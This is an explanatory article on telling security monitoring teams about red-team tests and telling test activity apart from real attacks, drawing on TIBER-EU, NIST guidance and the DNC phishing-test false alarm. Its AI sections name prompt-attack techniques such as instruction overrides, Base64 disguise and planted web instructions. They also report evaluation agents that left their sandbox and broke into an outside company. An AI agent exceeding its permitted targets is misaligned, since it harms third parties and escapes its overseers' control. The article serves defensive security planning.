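# Telling security monitoring about an AI red-team test, and separating test activity from a real attack

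## Why does an AI red-team test look like an attack to the people watching?

Red teaming means attacking an organisation's systems with its permission, to find out how well the systems and their defenders hold up. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to *Kriegsspiel*, the Prussian army's table-top war game of 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. The RAND Corporation kept the colours for its Cold War simulations, with red for the Soviet Union, and the US National Security Agency brought red teams into computer security in the 1980s. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the term has also covered attempts to make AI systems misbehave.

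A good red-team test sets off the same alarms as a real intrusion because the red team does what an intruder would do. Someone then has to work out whether it is a test or an attack, often quickly and with partial information. AI makes this harder because the attacker may be a program that chooses its own next step, and the people watching may work for a different company from the people testing.

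### The people involved

The red team carries out the simulated attack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *Red Team Blue Team Approach* describes its members as "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack". This authorisation separates them from criminals doing the same work. In AI testing, the red team can include test agents, which are AI models that attack the targets using tools such as a command line or a browser.

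The monitoring team watches for attacks and responds to them. Security people also call it the blue team or the security operations centre (SOC).

The control team is a handful of people inside the tested organisation who know about the test and can stop it. The clearest definition comes from TIBER-EU, a framework for controlled attacks on banks and other critical firms that the European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks published in 2018. According to the ECB's *What is TIBER-EU?*, only the control team knows that a test is happening, so the blue team has no foreknowledge of it. Elsewhere the control team is called the white team, white cell or trusted agents.

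Deconfliction is the procedure for establishing whether a detected event belongs to an authorised test. TrustedSec, a consultancy that sells such tests, gives an example in its *Red Team Engagement Guide*. A tester gets into a building and plugs a device into the network. The network's access control alerts the SOC to an unknown device, which can cause panic until someone inside the firm establishes whose it is.

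Testers deliberately make a red-team test resemble a real attack. TIBER-EU tests copy the tactics, techniques and procedures of real attackers to help a firm assess its protection, detection and response, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). If a monitoring team could recognise a test because it was clumsy, the team would learn little about how ready it is for a competent attacker.

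### From log entry to containment

A test agent that has taken over a workstation might try a stolen password on a file server at 02:14. The server would log the account, source address, time and result. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current incident response guide, calls this an event, which it defines as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets.

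There are far too many log lines for people to read, so software filters them, correlates entries from different machines and passes a small remainder to the monitoring team as alerts. An attack step can be logged without raising an alert. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) suggests that monitoring teams search their logs for steps that nobody detected, for example because the system that logged them did not yet send its logs to the monitoring tools.

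Suppose the login does raise an alert, perhaps because that account has never used that server before. An analyst opens the alert and looks for related activity. The event may turn out to be an adverse event, which Nelson and colleagues define as one with a negative consequence, whatever its cause. So far, none of this depends on whether the activity was authorized.

The NIST guide takes its definition of an incident from a 2014 US federal statute. An event is an incident if it puts the secrecy, accuracy or availability of data or systems at risk, or is about to, "without lawful authority". It also counts if it breaks the law or the organisation's security policy, or imminently threatens to. A red team working within its scope has lawful authority, which an intruder lacks. But both produce the same log line, because the permission is recorded elsewhere, in a contract or planning document,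 so an analyst can't tell from the data on screen whether the activity is authorised.

If the event meets the organisation's criteria, the monitoring team declares an incident. Triage follows, first to confirm that an incident has really occurred and then to estimate its severity and urgency. To contain the incident and keep the damage from spreading, responders might disable the account, disconnect the workstation or take a service offline. According to the guide, the organisation's incident policy should specify in advance who may take these steps.

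Responders also have to choose between acting at once and watching the attacker for a while to learn more, which Nelson and colleagues treat as a trade-off against a quick return to normal operations. Watching is more attractive if they suspect the attacker is a colleague, but if they are wrong, it gives a real intruder more time.

### Three kinds of AI test, and who sees them

Much AI red teaming raises no alarm. Majumdar and colleagues criticize current practice for concentrating on flaws in individual models and neglecting the systems around them, and they describe the typical exercise as structured testing in a controlled environment with the developer's cooperation. A monitoring team may never notice a test like that on an unreleased model. Alarms become likely when testers send hostile prompts to a model in service, AI agents attack a working network, or a laboratory measures how well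 a model can hack.

Testers usually attack a deployed model with hostile prompts, as a real attacker would. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) describes the main techniques. The tester types an instruction that overrides the operator's, disguises a forbidden request in Base64, or plants an instruction in a web page that the model will later read. Because a language model may answer the same input differently each time, the guide advises testers to decide in advance how many times they will repeat an attack. In the application's logs, this can look like one account sending the same hostile request over and over, as a determined abuser would.

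Two companies may be watching. The business that runs the application has its own logs and input filters, but the language model behind the application often runs at another company, the model provider, which also looks for abuse. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on a break-in by its own test agents describes systems in its standard customer deployments that detect dangerous cybersecurity tasks and block them before they reach a model. The customer's control team can confirm within its own company that a test is legitimate, but the provider won't know about the test unless someone tells it.

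Where a test runs affects who gets the alerts. Testing on a staging system, a near-copy of the live one, avoids affecting real users and setting off most of the live alarms, but the results may not carry over to the live system. A test on the live system runs against the real detection measures, and the Japan AI Safety Institute warns that it can fill the logs of firewalls and intrusion detection systems.

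AI agents can also attack an organisation's network much as a human red team would, looking for weak passwords, unpatched servers and routes from one machine to the next. In this case, the organisation's own monitoring team or an outside contractor sees the activity. OpenAI recommends that organisations "continuously and autonomously" run their own red-team agents against production systems, to check that the most important security guarantees still hold. This would make deconfliction harder, because the monitoring team could never rule out the test by date, as it can when a conventional test has fixed start and end dates.

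Laboratories also run cyber capability evaluations to learn how good a model is at hacking before they release it. The laboratory turns the model into an agent and gives it targets inside a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet and the laboratory's other systems. ExploitGym, one of the evaluations that OpenAI uses, measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI runs it without the filters that block such work in its products, because with them on, the model would show less than it can do. The people who monitor the laboratory's infrastructure see the resulting activity.

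During a test, the agent scans, breaks in and collects credentials because its task rewards it for doing so. If any of this activity reaches equipment that the sandbox shares with the rest of the laboratory, such as a server that supplies software packages, the monitoring tools raise the same alert they would for an intruder. Laboratories do not always call this red teaming, which makes some sense because they are testing the model rather than the monitoring team, but the test activity still has to be distinguished from a real attack.

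The laboratory may be worse placed than the bank in two respects. First, human testers have agreed to a scope and will answer the telephone, while an agent in an evaluation has a task and a set of technical barriers, and those barriers may be all that keeps it in scope. Second, an exercise that nobody thinks of as a red-team test may well have no control team, so the analyst has no named person who knows what is running and can stop it.

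### Three explanations for one alert

An alert during any of these tests has one of three explanations. It may come from authorised test activity, where the red team or the test agent is doing what it has permission to do. It may come from out-of-bounds test activity, which exceeds what anyone authorised, such as a wrong target, a forbidden technique or an agent outside its sandbox. Or it may have nothing to do with the test, in which case the cause could be an intruder or routine work such as an administrator's maintenance job.

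The table sets out what a wrong judgement costs. Its last row takes the case that matters most, a real intruder.

| What is really happening | Responders conclude: authorised test | Responders conclude: out-of-bounds test | Responders conclude: unrelated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised test activity | Correct | The control team halts a sound test and loses its results | Responders lock accounts and shut down services for nothing, and may alert regulators or police |
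| Out-of-bounds test activity | The test continues and the damage spreads, possibly to other companies | Correct | Responders hunt an outsider while the people who could switch the test off hear nothing |
| A real intruder | Responders close the alert and the intruder keeps access | The control team stops the test, everyone relaxes, and the intruder carries on | Correct |

A needless shutdown is usually the less harmful mistake because the control team soon hears about it, as services stop and people complain. It can still do serious harm if it affects a payment system or a hospital's records, and a firm that has notified a regulator of a breach must then explain that there was none.

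An ignored intrusion has no such built-in correction, because once an analyst has closed a ticket as "red team", nobody has a reason to reopen it. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search for the extent of an incident can let it continue indefinitely on other targets. A false "test" label leads to no search at all. The Japan AI Safety Institute tells red teams to prepare for a real attack during the exercise, to avoid wrong or late responses.

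During a busy test, analysts can easily mistake a real attack for test activity because the test causes most of the alerts. Suppose the red team causes 195 of a week's 200 alerts and an intruder causes the other five. An analyst who attributes every alert to the test would be right about 97.5 per cent of them but miss the entire intrusion.

### Why "it is our test" does not establish "it is safe"

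An analyst who stops investigating after tracing an alert to the organisation's own test knows where the activity comes from, but not whether it is within the test's scope or doing harm.

A test can do harm even when it stays within scope, so an analyst who sees a server fail during a test is seeing a real outage. The Japan AI Safety Institute cautions that red teaming on a live system may bring services down unexpectedly, and that hostile inputs can degrade a model that learns from its users. It therefore wants the parties to discuss beforehand how fully they could restore the system.

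A test can also go beyond its scope while the visible signs are still minor. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders traced a port sweep (a search for open network services) to one of the company's own ExploitGym evaluations and advised that the run did not need to stop. About two weeks later, agents in evaluations of the same kind broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

The second half of NIST's definition of an incident covers any violation of law, security policy or acceptable-use rules, with no exception for the organisation's own testers. A test agent that leaves its permitted targets has therefore caused an incident, even if the people who launched it had permission to do so. A company's internal sign-off can authorise attacks only on its own systems.

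## Should the monitoring team be told before the test?

Whether to tell the monitoring team depends on what the organisation wants to find out. If the test measures how well the team would catch an intruder on an ordinary day, warning them spoils it. If it checks whether a chatbot gives dangerous answers, the team's alertness makes little difference to the result, and secrecy mostly wastes people's time and disrupts their sleep. People who disagree about giving notice may have different tests in mind.

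### Four arrangements

In an unannounced test, the monitoring team is not told in advance. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115) calls this covert testing, in which senior management knows about the test and permits it but the IT staff are unaware of it. Such a test shows whether people notice an attack while busy with other work, and how they respond. It is a poor way to compile a list of flaws, because covert testers don't try every control. According to NIST, they normally get in through the most rudimentary weaknesses.

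In a partly announced test, the team knows that a test will happen within a certain period but doesn't know the targets, methods or exact dates. NIST may mean something like this when it writes that covert testing can take place "with or without warning", though it doesn't elaborate. The length of the period affects what the test measures. Analysts who expect a test sometime this quarter will probably return to their normal habits within a week or two, so the result should be close to their everyday performance. The result is less representative if they expect the test on a particular day, because they will be watching for it.

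In a fully announced test, the team knows the dates, targets and methods, and often the addresses the attack will come from. NIST calls this overt testing, meaning that the IT staff know about the test and consent to it. They can advise the testers on how to limit the damage and learn by watching. The result shows whether the monitoring tools record and flag the attack, and whether staff can investigate it when they are looking for it.

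In purple teaming, the red team and the monitoring team work together openly. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) describes one version, in which the red team repeats an attack one step at a time while the defenders report each notification, alert and blocked action. The two teams can then tell which steps left no trace in the logs, which were logged but not detected, and which raised an alert that an analyst misjudged, since each of these faults needs a different fix. But purple teaming shows very little about whether anyone would have noticed the attack unprompted.

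The organisation should write down whichever arrangement it chooses. *Planning for Information Security Testing*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, puts this in the rules of engagement, the document in which testers and client agree on the limits of a test.

### Expecting an attack changes the result

The detection rate from an announced test can overstate how often the monitoring team catches attacks it doesn't expect. Suppose, using invented figures, that analysts look closely at 30 per cent of a certain kind of alert on an ordinary night, and at 80 per cent in a week when they expect a red team. The red team sets off three such alerts, and one close look is enough to catch it. If each alert has the same chance of a close look, independently of the others, the analysts miss the red team about 34 per cent of the time on an ordinary night (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), but less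 than 1 per cent of the time in the announced week (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

A failure in an announced test is more informative than a success, because analysts who miss an attack they expected would very likely also miss it if they hadn't been told.

Telling the monitoring team in advance has little effect on automatic detection, because detection rules work the same way whatever the staff expect. An announced test therefore measures the rules fairly, provided nobody adjusts them beforehand. An organisation that only wants to know whether its tools would flag a stolen password gains little from secrecy.

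A warning can also bias the results in the opposite direction. An analyst who spots an attack but thinks it is probably the red team has less reason to wake a manager or cut off a server, so a warning may improve detection but weaken the response. One of the ECB's reasons for ending secrecy partway through a test is to keep a monitoring team that suspects a test following its normal procedures. Partly announced tests seem especially exposed to this problem, because the team knows that a test may be under way but has no details to check an alert against.

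### The case for secrecy

EU financial authorities are the strictest about keeping the test secret from the monitoring team. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) explains that a firm that tells its monitoring team will not learn how well it detects and responds to unexpected attacks. If the firm or its control team inappropriately discloses details to the monitoring team, the authority may withhold its attestation, the signed confirmation that the test met the rules. Without an attestation, authorities in other countries that use TIBER-EU will not recognise the test, though the ECB says the firm may still finish it for its own benefit.

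The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires some financial firms to run such tests, which it calls threat-led penetration tests. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which follows the TIBER-EU method. In the preamble, the Commission calls for covert testing, with codenames that don't reveal the test to outsiders. It argues that security staff who know about a test would probably be "more observant and alert than during normal working conditions", which would alter the outcome. Staff outside the control team may therefore be told of a test only for cogent reasons and with the prior agreement of the test managers, the officials who oversee the test for the authority. The Commission gives the example of telling a member of the monitoring team who has detected the test, so that it stays secret from everyone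 else.

NIST gives much the same reason for regarding covert tests as a better indication of everyday security, namely that system administrators "will not have heightened awareness". Neither body supports the claim with figures, but it is plausible, and the financial authorities' preference for an unwarned team makes sense given what they want to know.

Keeping the test secret also tests people other than the analysts. In a real attack, somebody has to wake the head of security, persuade the owner of a payment system to take it offline and decide whether to call the regulator. The ECB treats this escalation as a key part of the test, and wants the control team to interrupt it only if it would cause unwanted business damage or involve outside parties when that isn't feasible. If the team knows it is an exercise, it may follow the same steps, but nobody has to make the decision under pressure.

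The test has to stay secret from contractors too. The ECB counts staff at the firm's service providers as part of the monitoring team, unless they are on the control team. A bank that pays another company to watch its network would therefore normally not tell that company's analysts about the test.

### When the secret has to end

The Commission wants the active part of a test to last at least 12 weeks, which is a long time to deceive capable colleagues. If the monitoring team detects some of the red team's work, the control team doesn't have to reveal the test. The ECB suggests using a cover story, such as a local penetration test, or pausing until the defenders relax. It adds that red teams often make the mistake of resuming after a pause with the same methods the defenders already detected.

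Sometimes a cover story is no longer safe or no longer believable. The ECB lists circumstances in which the control team may have to reveal the test:

- A real attack begins during the test, and the monitoring team needs to know which activity belongs to which attacker.
- The monitoring team is about to contain the simulated attack in a way that would disrupt critical services.
- The monitoring team has called in the police, a government authority or other banks, and the control team could not stop it.
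- The monitoring team has detected so much that the secret is beyond repair.

The test can then continue as limited purple teaming if the control team proposes it and the test manager agrees. The Commission describes this as a last resort. In one form, "catch-and-release", the defenders, red team and control team open a dedicated channel. When the defenders detect something within agreed parts of the network, they report it on that channel, and the red team confirms or denies responsibility. If the red team is responsible, the defenders release the account or machine they blocked, and the attack continues. The defenders know that a test is running but need not know its scenarios. In a war game, they also know what the red team is trying to reach.

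Catch-and-release resembles a partly announced test, but notice comes only after the first detections. Unlike early notice, this lets the organisation first measure whether its team notices an attack unprompted, though the rest of the response is somewhat less realistic.

### Evidence from forewarned guards

Direct measurements of how foreknowledge affects a monitoring team are hard to find. One documented case involves armed guards at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which makes nuclear weapons components and stores enriched uranium. On 26 June 2003, the guards defeated all four simulated attacks on the site, although computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two. The result made the site manager suspicious.

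*Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, 2004) describes a test in which two participating guards had watched simulations of all four attacks the day before. The order of the attacks was confidential, but the inspectors watched the simulations and found that certain events would reveal which attack was under way. Both guards denied that seeing the simulations had affected what they did or what they told others. The inspectors nevertheless called the results tainted and advised against relying on them.

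The case is weaker evidence than it first appears. It compares the results of only four attacks with a computer prediction that may have been too pessimistic. The inspectors judged that the preview could have affected the outcome but did not estimate by how much. The guards also knew that an exercise was taking place, because participants wear laser equipment that registers simulated gunshots. The preview gave the two the content of the attacks. The case is therefore evidence about the effect of announcing a test fully rather than partly, and has little bearing on whether to give any warning at all.

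The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, and several described leaks going back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had disclosed which building and wall the attackers would choose, what the target was, and whether there would be a diversion. For one exercise in late 2000 or early 2001, guards reportedly had about three weeks' notice of the target and the exact number of attackers. The inspectors found the witnesses credible but found no documents to support or refute their accounts. Two employees of Wackenhut, the guard contractor, denied the allegations.

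Some of the testimony shows how defenders can prepare for a test even if they know only its date. Witnesses said that managers swapped in their best-prepared guards and kept others armed on stand-by, which could add six or seven responders to a shift. A Wackenhut official had acknowledged the use of stand-by guards to a senior department official. The company's remedy was to record where its guards were at a given moment and start the exercise from those positions.

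A monitoring team could do much the same. Its manager could put the best analyst on the night shift during the week of the test, or ask an extra person to stay late. If the team knows the target, someone could write a new detection rule for that server. This need not be cheating, since most people prepare for an exam when they know the date. An organisation that announces a test can at least compare the roster and rule changes with those of a normal week, a check similar to Wackenhut's remedy.

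Wackenhut helped plan the tests in which its own guards took part, and part of its pay depended on meeting the department's requirements. An outside monitoring company may also have similar incentives if it knows about a test in advance and its contract is up for renewal.

The Y-12 case is evidence for the direction of advance notice's effect on people, but for little else. The size of any effect there doesn't carry over to security analysts. Guards who know which building the attackers will choose can park trucks there as barricades, as witnesses said the Y-12 guards did. Analysts face an attack that may last for weeks and take many routes, and software does much of the monitoring.

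It also shows how easily test details leak. The U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) covers another leak at the same site that year. According to the trade-press account *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, the government emailed the test to the site's main contractor, which forwarded it to a manager at the security contractor. It reached shift captains and their subordinates, who treated it as a "training aid". The email had not included a specific instruction to keep the test secret. Anyone who plans to announce only part of a test should expect the rest to leak in the same way.

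### The case for notice

A monitoring team that doesn't know about a test responds to it as a real attack, which can take hours of staff time. In *6 things to do before you bring in a red team*, Hencinski, Fornes and Blanton (2020) of Expel, a company that monitors other firms' networks, advise "The more people in the know, the better." They present the practical question as how many people the organisation will wake at two in the morning. They report sometimes waiting more than 12 hours for a customer to confirm that suspicious activity came from an authorised test, and most monitoring teams keep working until they have that confirmation. They have also seen a real attack arrive during a test, when a tired team is least able to deal with it.

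Containment can also do more damage than the red team. Hencinski and colleagues recall a busy holiday weekend when responders mistook a red team for a real intruder and almost brought down a shop payment (point-of-sale) system. In another example, the red team is using an account called "sql_boss". Red teams like accounts that belong to software because these often have wide access, but disabling one may stop a critical application that depends on it. Responders who think a real attacker has the account may decide to take that risk.

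These arguments are good, but not all of them support advance notice. The point-of-sale system stayed up because the responders had a direct line to the red team and could check quickly. The 12-hour waits came from slow confirmation. Someone who knows about the test and answers the phone can help with both problems, even when the test is unannounced. NIST describes such an arrangement, in which a trusted third party makes sure the organisation doesn't start responding before verifying that the attack is real.

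Expel's approach falls between secrecy and full notice. Its analysts first treat a red team as a real threat, which exercises their skills and shows the customer what it is paying for. Once someone confirms the test, the analysts stand down for the night, then follow new leads during office hours for two business days before writing a report. The customer learns whether the analysts catch the attack and how they begin their response, but not how they would cope with a third consecutive night of it. That seems a sensible trade for many organisations, though Expel bears part of the burden of long unannounced tests and so has an interest in the answer.

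Keeping the test secret may also damage staff trust, though the evidence for this is thin. Analysts may resent having given up a weekend to chase their own colleagues. A cover story makes this worse because the control team has told them something false about a security event, and they may not believe a manager who later explains away an alert as routine testing. The ECB comes closest to acknowledging the problem, noting that defenders can find it hard to switch to cooperation straight after the attack phase. Its control team guidance also recommends confidentiality agreements, partly to protect members who must keep a secret from the people they work with every day.

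NIST reports that overt tests are cheaper, less risky and more common than covert ones. Covert testers have to scan slowly to stay unnoticed, and the client pays for the extra time. The ECB regards one TIBER-EU test every three years as the norm because of the expense. An organisation that wants to test more often will have to announce most of its tests or make them much smaller.

### Applying the choice to AI

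The secrecy rules come from finance, where the purpose is to test a firm's defences as a whole. AI red teaming often has a narrower aim, and the Japan AI Safety Institute advises red teams to tell organisations whose systems an attack may affect about the test's content, scope and schedule. Because a test can flood the logs, the institute also suggests that red teams consult those concerned and, where necessary, ask them to temporarily suppress alerts or exclude the target from monitoring.

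This advice is hard to reconcile with the institute's own definition of red teaming, which includes checking how well the organisation's response works, because nobody can check the response to an alert that has been switched off. The guide sorts tests by how much the attackers know, where the test runs and whether people or software carry out the attacks, but not by how much the defenders know. A reader trying to keep the logs tidy could therefore easily decide whether the defenders know about the test without considering the question.

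When a red team tests whether hostile prompts can make a chatbot misbehave, the monitoring team should normally know in advance. Telling them doesn't change how the model answers. If they don't know, an analyst who sees hundreds of hostile prompts from one account may block it halfway through the test, and the red team will have measured how quickly the account was blocked instead of how the model behaves.

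Telling the analysts is a separate decision from switching off the defences. The Japan AI Safety Institute mentions temporarily lifting protective measures during tests on a live system. If the operator removes the input filter, the red team learns how the model behaves without it. That may be useful, but a real attacker would face the filter. The safer default is to tell the analysts and leave the filters and alerts running.

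Secrecy is worthwhile if the operator wants to know whether its staff notice abuse, because an analyst who already knows the tester's account will recognise it at once. The operator could announce the main series of prompts, which would measure the model and its filters, and run a small unannounced series from other accounts to measure the staff. A control team would know about both.

**AI agents attacking a live network** are the case closest to the financial tests. If the aim is to find out how the defenders perform, the argument for secrecy applies almost fully, whether a person or a model is typing the commands. The arguments for notice also apply, perhaps more strongly, because an agent can work through the night as easily as during the day, while the analysts cannot.

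The financial rules don't address the risk that an AI agent may go beyond its permitted targets without any person deciding that it should. A monitoring team that believes it is facing a real intruder will try to stop the agent, which provides a backup if the controls on the agent fail. Informed analysts may let the same activity through because they recognise the source. Telling the team is therefore safe only if it also learns which targets, accounts and hours are permitted, so that it treats everything else as an incident.

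If agents attack a network every day, as in the continuous testing that OpenAI recommends, the monitoring team will soon know about it. The test is then permanent and partly announced. This weakens the usual objection to giving notice, because the team is always under test and its detection rate during testing is its everyday rate. However, analysts may get used to attributing odd behaviour to the agents. An occasional unannounced attack by a different red team, using different methods, would show whether that has happened. This suggestion comes from practice with human red teams and still needs to be tried with agents.

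A capability evaluation in a sandbox doesn't test the people who monitor the laboratory's infrastructure, so keeping them uninformed doesn't improve the measurement. They should know when each run starts and ends, which machines it includes, which connections it may use and who can stop it. If they then see activity outside those limits, they won't need a long debate about whether it might be part of the evaluation.

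The monitoring team needs to know more than that a run exists. In OpenAI's port sweep in June 2026, a notice listing the addresses that the agents might contact would have let the responders check whether the activity stayed within that list, after they had asked whose activity it was.

To check whether its monitoring team would catch an escaped agent, a laboratory can also run a separate, unannounced test. In this test, a human red team imitates an escape along a route that the control team has approved and can close. The monitoring team would still get full notice of the real evaluations.

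## Who has to know if the monitoring team does not?

Even a secret test needs a few people who know about it. Somebody must be able to stop the red team, and to hold back the defenders if their response is about to do more damage than the attack. In TIBER-EU tests, the control team does this. It also plans the test, hires the red team, manages the risks and keeps the firm's board informed, according to the ECB's control team guidance. Some outside companies may also need to know, because they will see the attack and act on it.

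### Building the control team

The ECB wants the control team to be as small as possible but gives no number, because firms differ in size and in how much they outsource. The members together need the skills to run a test, enough knowledge of the business to foresee what an attack might break, and enough authority to make critical decisions. The ECB advises choosing specialists with the broadest knowledge, so that fewer people need to know about the test.

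The board delegates the day-to-day running of the test to the control team lead, who needs a mandate to take full control of the testing process and direct access to senior management. A lead who had to ask permission before halting an attack on a payment system would probably be too slow. For the same reason, the lead should have a deputy who is available at all times. The firm can hire a lead from outside, but not from the company that supplies the red team, because that would create a conflict of interest.

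The most senior member is an executive, typically the chief operating officer or the head of information security. The executive does little of the daily work, but the lead can consult them in confidence. Lawyers and purchasing staff may help occasionally. The firm tells them the outline of the test and that it must stay secret, and may ask them to sign a confidentiality agreement, as the regular members do at the start.

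The financial authority's test manager must approve the team's membership but does not belong to it. A company outside finance usually has no such official, so nobody independent checks whether its team's lead has enough authority.

The ECB's estimates of the time involved are high for what is often a second job:

| Phase | Length | Lead, hours per week | Each other member, hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|
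| Preparation | 24 weeks | 4–8 | 2–4 |
| Research on likely attackers | 4–6 weeks | 8–16 | 4–8 |
| Red teaming | 14–15 weeks | 10–30 | 8–16 |
| Closure | 18 weeks | 8–12 | 4–8 |

Over the whole test, this adds up to 412 to 954 hours for the lead and 248 to 528 for each of the other members. These are rough estimates, which the ECB expects to vary with the firm and the test. At 30 hours a week, the lead has little time for other work, yet has to look as if nothing unusual is going on. The ECB acknowledges that members may struggle to do their normal jobs without raising suspicion.

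### Finding out what the monitoring team is doing

The control team's members usually aren't on the monitoring team, but they have to hear about a detection before the response escalates too far. For tests that EU law requires, the European Commission obliges firms to make sure the control team learns of any detection by the firm's own staff or a service provider's.

One solution is to tell the people whom the monitoring team would call anyway. The ECB's framework document recommends having trusted contacts at the top of the chain through which staff escalate security incidents. These contacts hear about incidents without having to ask, whereas a manager who suddenly starts asking about alerts may give the test away.

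However, the control team may learn of a detection late. An analyst can disconnect a server before telephoning anyone senior. The red team can partly help, and the European Commission expects testers to watch the defenders and report possible detections to the control team. Testers will notice that a stolen account has stopped working, but probably not that someone is drafting a report to the police. Read access to the monitoring team's incident tickets would help the control team notice such a report, if one of its members can have that access without attracting attention.

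The software company GitLab's *Red Team Rules of Engagement* require at least one level of leadership in its incident response team to approve every "stealth operation", the company's term for an unannounced test. GitLab calls the people who know about the test "trusted participants" and gives them a private chat channel for each operation. TrustedSec also recommends including the SOC manager in the planning.

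If the analysts' manager knows about the test, the control team has someone close to the response who can hold it back. But the manager's decisions are no longer tested, and analysts may notice that their manager seems unusually calm. The ECB accepts a similar loss at a more senior level, since its trusted contacts can't respond as if they knew nothing. A company loses little by telling the manager if it mainly wants to train its analysts, but a bank that wants to test how well the manager makes decisions under pressure should choose someone else.

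### An escalation, step by step

Suppose a red team has stolen an administrator's account at a bank, and an analyst notices the account behaving strangely. The control team hears about it and asks the red team whether it is responsible. If it isn't, the bank may have a real intruder, and TrustedSec advises following the incident response plan exactly. When asked, GitLab's red team pauses its secret activities until it can give a definite answer. If the activity isn't its own, the person who asked can keep the test paused until the incident is over, so that responders don't have to separate two attacks.

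If the red team confirms that the activity is its own, the control team says nothing and lets the analysts investigate, which may include tracing the account's movements, copying a computer's memory for forensic analysis, or restarting an employee's laptop. TrustedSec considers this invaluable training because the analysts handle real attack tools under some stress.

At ten o'clock the shift leader wants to call the head of security. The ECB would normally allow the call, since escalation is part of the test. TrustedSec would step in sooner, as it advises clients to consider intervening when responders want to contact upper management, restart critical systems, or wipe and reinstall any machine. The difference may depend on who belongs to the control team. If an executive who knows about the test takes the call, the bank can check that the warning gets through and avoid alarming the whole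 board.

At eleven, the responders prepare to shut down the servers that process payments. The ECB's examples of uncontrolled escalation include shutting down critical servers, reporting the incident to the firm's supervisor and filing a police report. The lead should now pause the test and deal with the escalation. The control team should have foreseen this, because the European Commission requires it to assess the damage that the defenders' actions could do, including to other companies, as well as the damage from the attack.

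The lead should disclose as little as possible when intervening, so that the test can continue. In this example, the lead might speak only to the person about to order the shutdown, ask them to leave the servers on, and let everyone else keep investigating. Under the EU rules, the lead must consult the test managers first, so the lead must be able to reach one even at eleven at night.

Stopping a report to the regulator or the police requires more care. Reporting a real attack may be compulsory, and if the control team mistakes an attacker's activity for the red team's, it will suppress news of a real breach. The ECB tells control teams to work out beforehand how to avoid triggering such compulsory steps, which can also include contacting an outside incident response team or an information-sharing platform. The safest rule is probably to stop a report only if the red team has confirmed that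 it carried out the specific activity described, not just because a test is under way.

The control team then has to decide what happens to the test. GitLab makes this decision during planning, and its rules give four examples:

- The operation stays secret, and a trusted participant keeps the escalation in line with its goals.
- The company reveals the operation and continues it openly, while responders stop working on known red team activity.
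- A trusted participant tells the responders that one particular activity belongs to the red team, but not what else is going on. Everyone treats the affected systems as "virtually contained", and the red team gives up its access to them.
- The operation ends.

Virtual containment seems especially useful when servers are at risk. The defenders get credit for catching the attack, nobody has to shut anything down, and the red team loses what it would have lost in a real response. The drawback is that the responders learn a red team is active.

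### The Democratic Party's false alarm of August 2018

A control team inside one organisation can't contain an escalation that begins in another. In the early hours of 21 August 2018, the security firm Lookout and the cloud company DigitalOcean warned Bob Lord, chief security officer of the US Democratic National Committee (DNC), about a suspicious website. The site imitated the login page of VoteBuilder, the party's national voter database, and DigitalOcean hosted the account behind it.

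Barrow (2018), in *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test*, gives Lord's account of what followed. The DNC and NGP VAN, the company behind VoteBuilder, agreed they were looking at a nearly complete attempt to trick Democratic officials into giving up their passwords. DigitalOcean suspended the account, and the DNC contacted federal law enforcement.

The DNC also locked voter-file accounts across the country, which disrupted some canvassing and phone campaigning shortly before the midterm elections, according to Vice's *Democrats scared the shit out of themselves*. On Wednesday morning, more than a day after the first warning, Lord was still telling state parties that the attempt was proof of constant threats. By Thursday he was telling the Associated Press that it was "an unauthorized test, not an attack".

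The Michigan Democratic Party had commissioned the test. Reports differ on who carried it out. Barrow describes a hired contractor, while The Washington Times (2018) describes volunteer hackers. According to Gizmodo's *DNC Now Says Hacking Attempt Was Just a Phishing Test*, DigiDems built the fake page and ran the test as part of security training for the Michigan campaign.

The Michigan party could agree to a test of its own staff, but the fake page copied a system that NGP VAN owned and the national party relied on. Lord said neither the DNC nor any of its vendors had authorised the test. He still wanted to encourage such tests, provided that whoever runs them notifies the other parties who might see warning signs. Even in Michigan, few people seem to have known about the test. Barry Goodman, an influential DNC member from the state, said he and other prominent Democrats there had not known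 about it.

Telling Lord would have done the test very little harm, because it was meant to show how well the Michigan campaign protected itself and he wasn't one of the people whose habits it was measuring. With a name and a telephone number, he could probably have settled the matter before anyone locked an account or called the authorities. Keeping the test from him may even have ruined it, because the alarm went off while the phishing attempt was, in his words, "not yet operational".

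Telling Lookout would have been harder, because the testers couldn't have known which security firm would find the page. But Lookout reported the page to the DNC. Testers can't notify every outsider who might see an attack, so they should make sure that whoever would receive an outsider's report knows about the test.

### Which outsiders need notice

The control team should consider every company whose equipment the test will use, attack or imitate, and ask what that company would do if it saw the activity without an explanation. For most tests the list includes:

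- **Managed detection firms**, which watch a customer's network under contract. If the test is unannounced, notice should go to a trusted senior contact at the firm and not to its analysts. The ECB suggests raising the matter early and confidentially, and a few of the provider's staff may join the control team. Hencinski and colleagues advise customers to agree in advance how the firm will respond to a red team.
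- **Cloud hosts**, both the one that holds the target systems and the one from which the red team attacks. DigitalOcean's response in 2018 shows how a host can end a test by suspending an account.
- **The model provider**, if the red team will send hostile prompts to another company's model or run a test agent on one. The provider may take the testers for abusers and cut them off.
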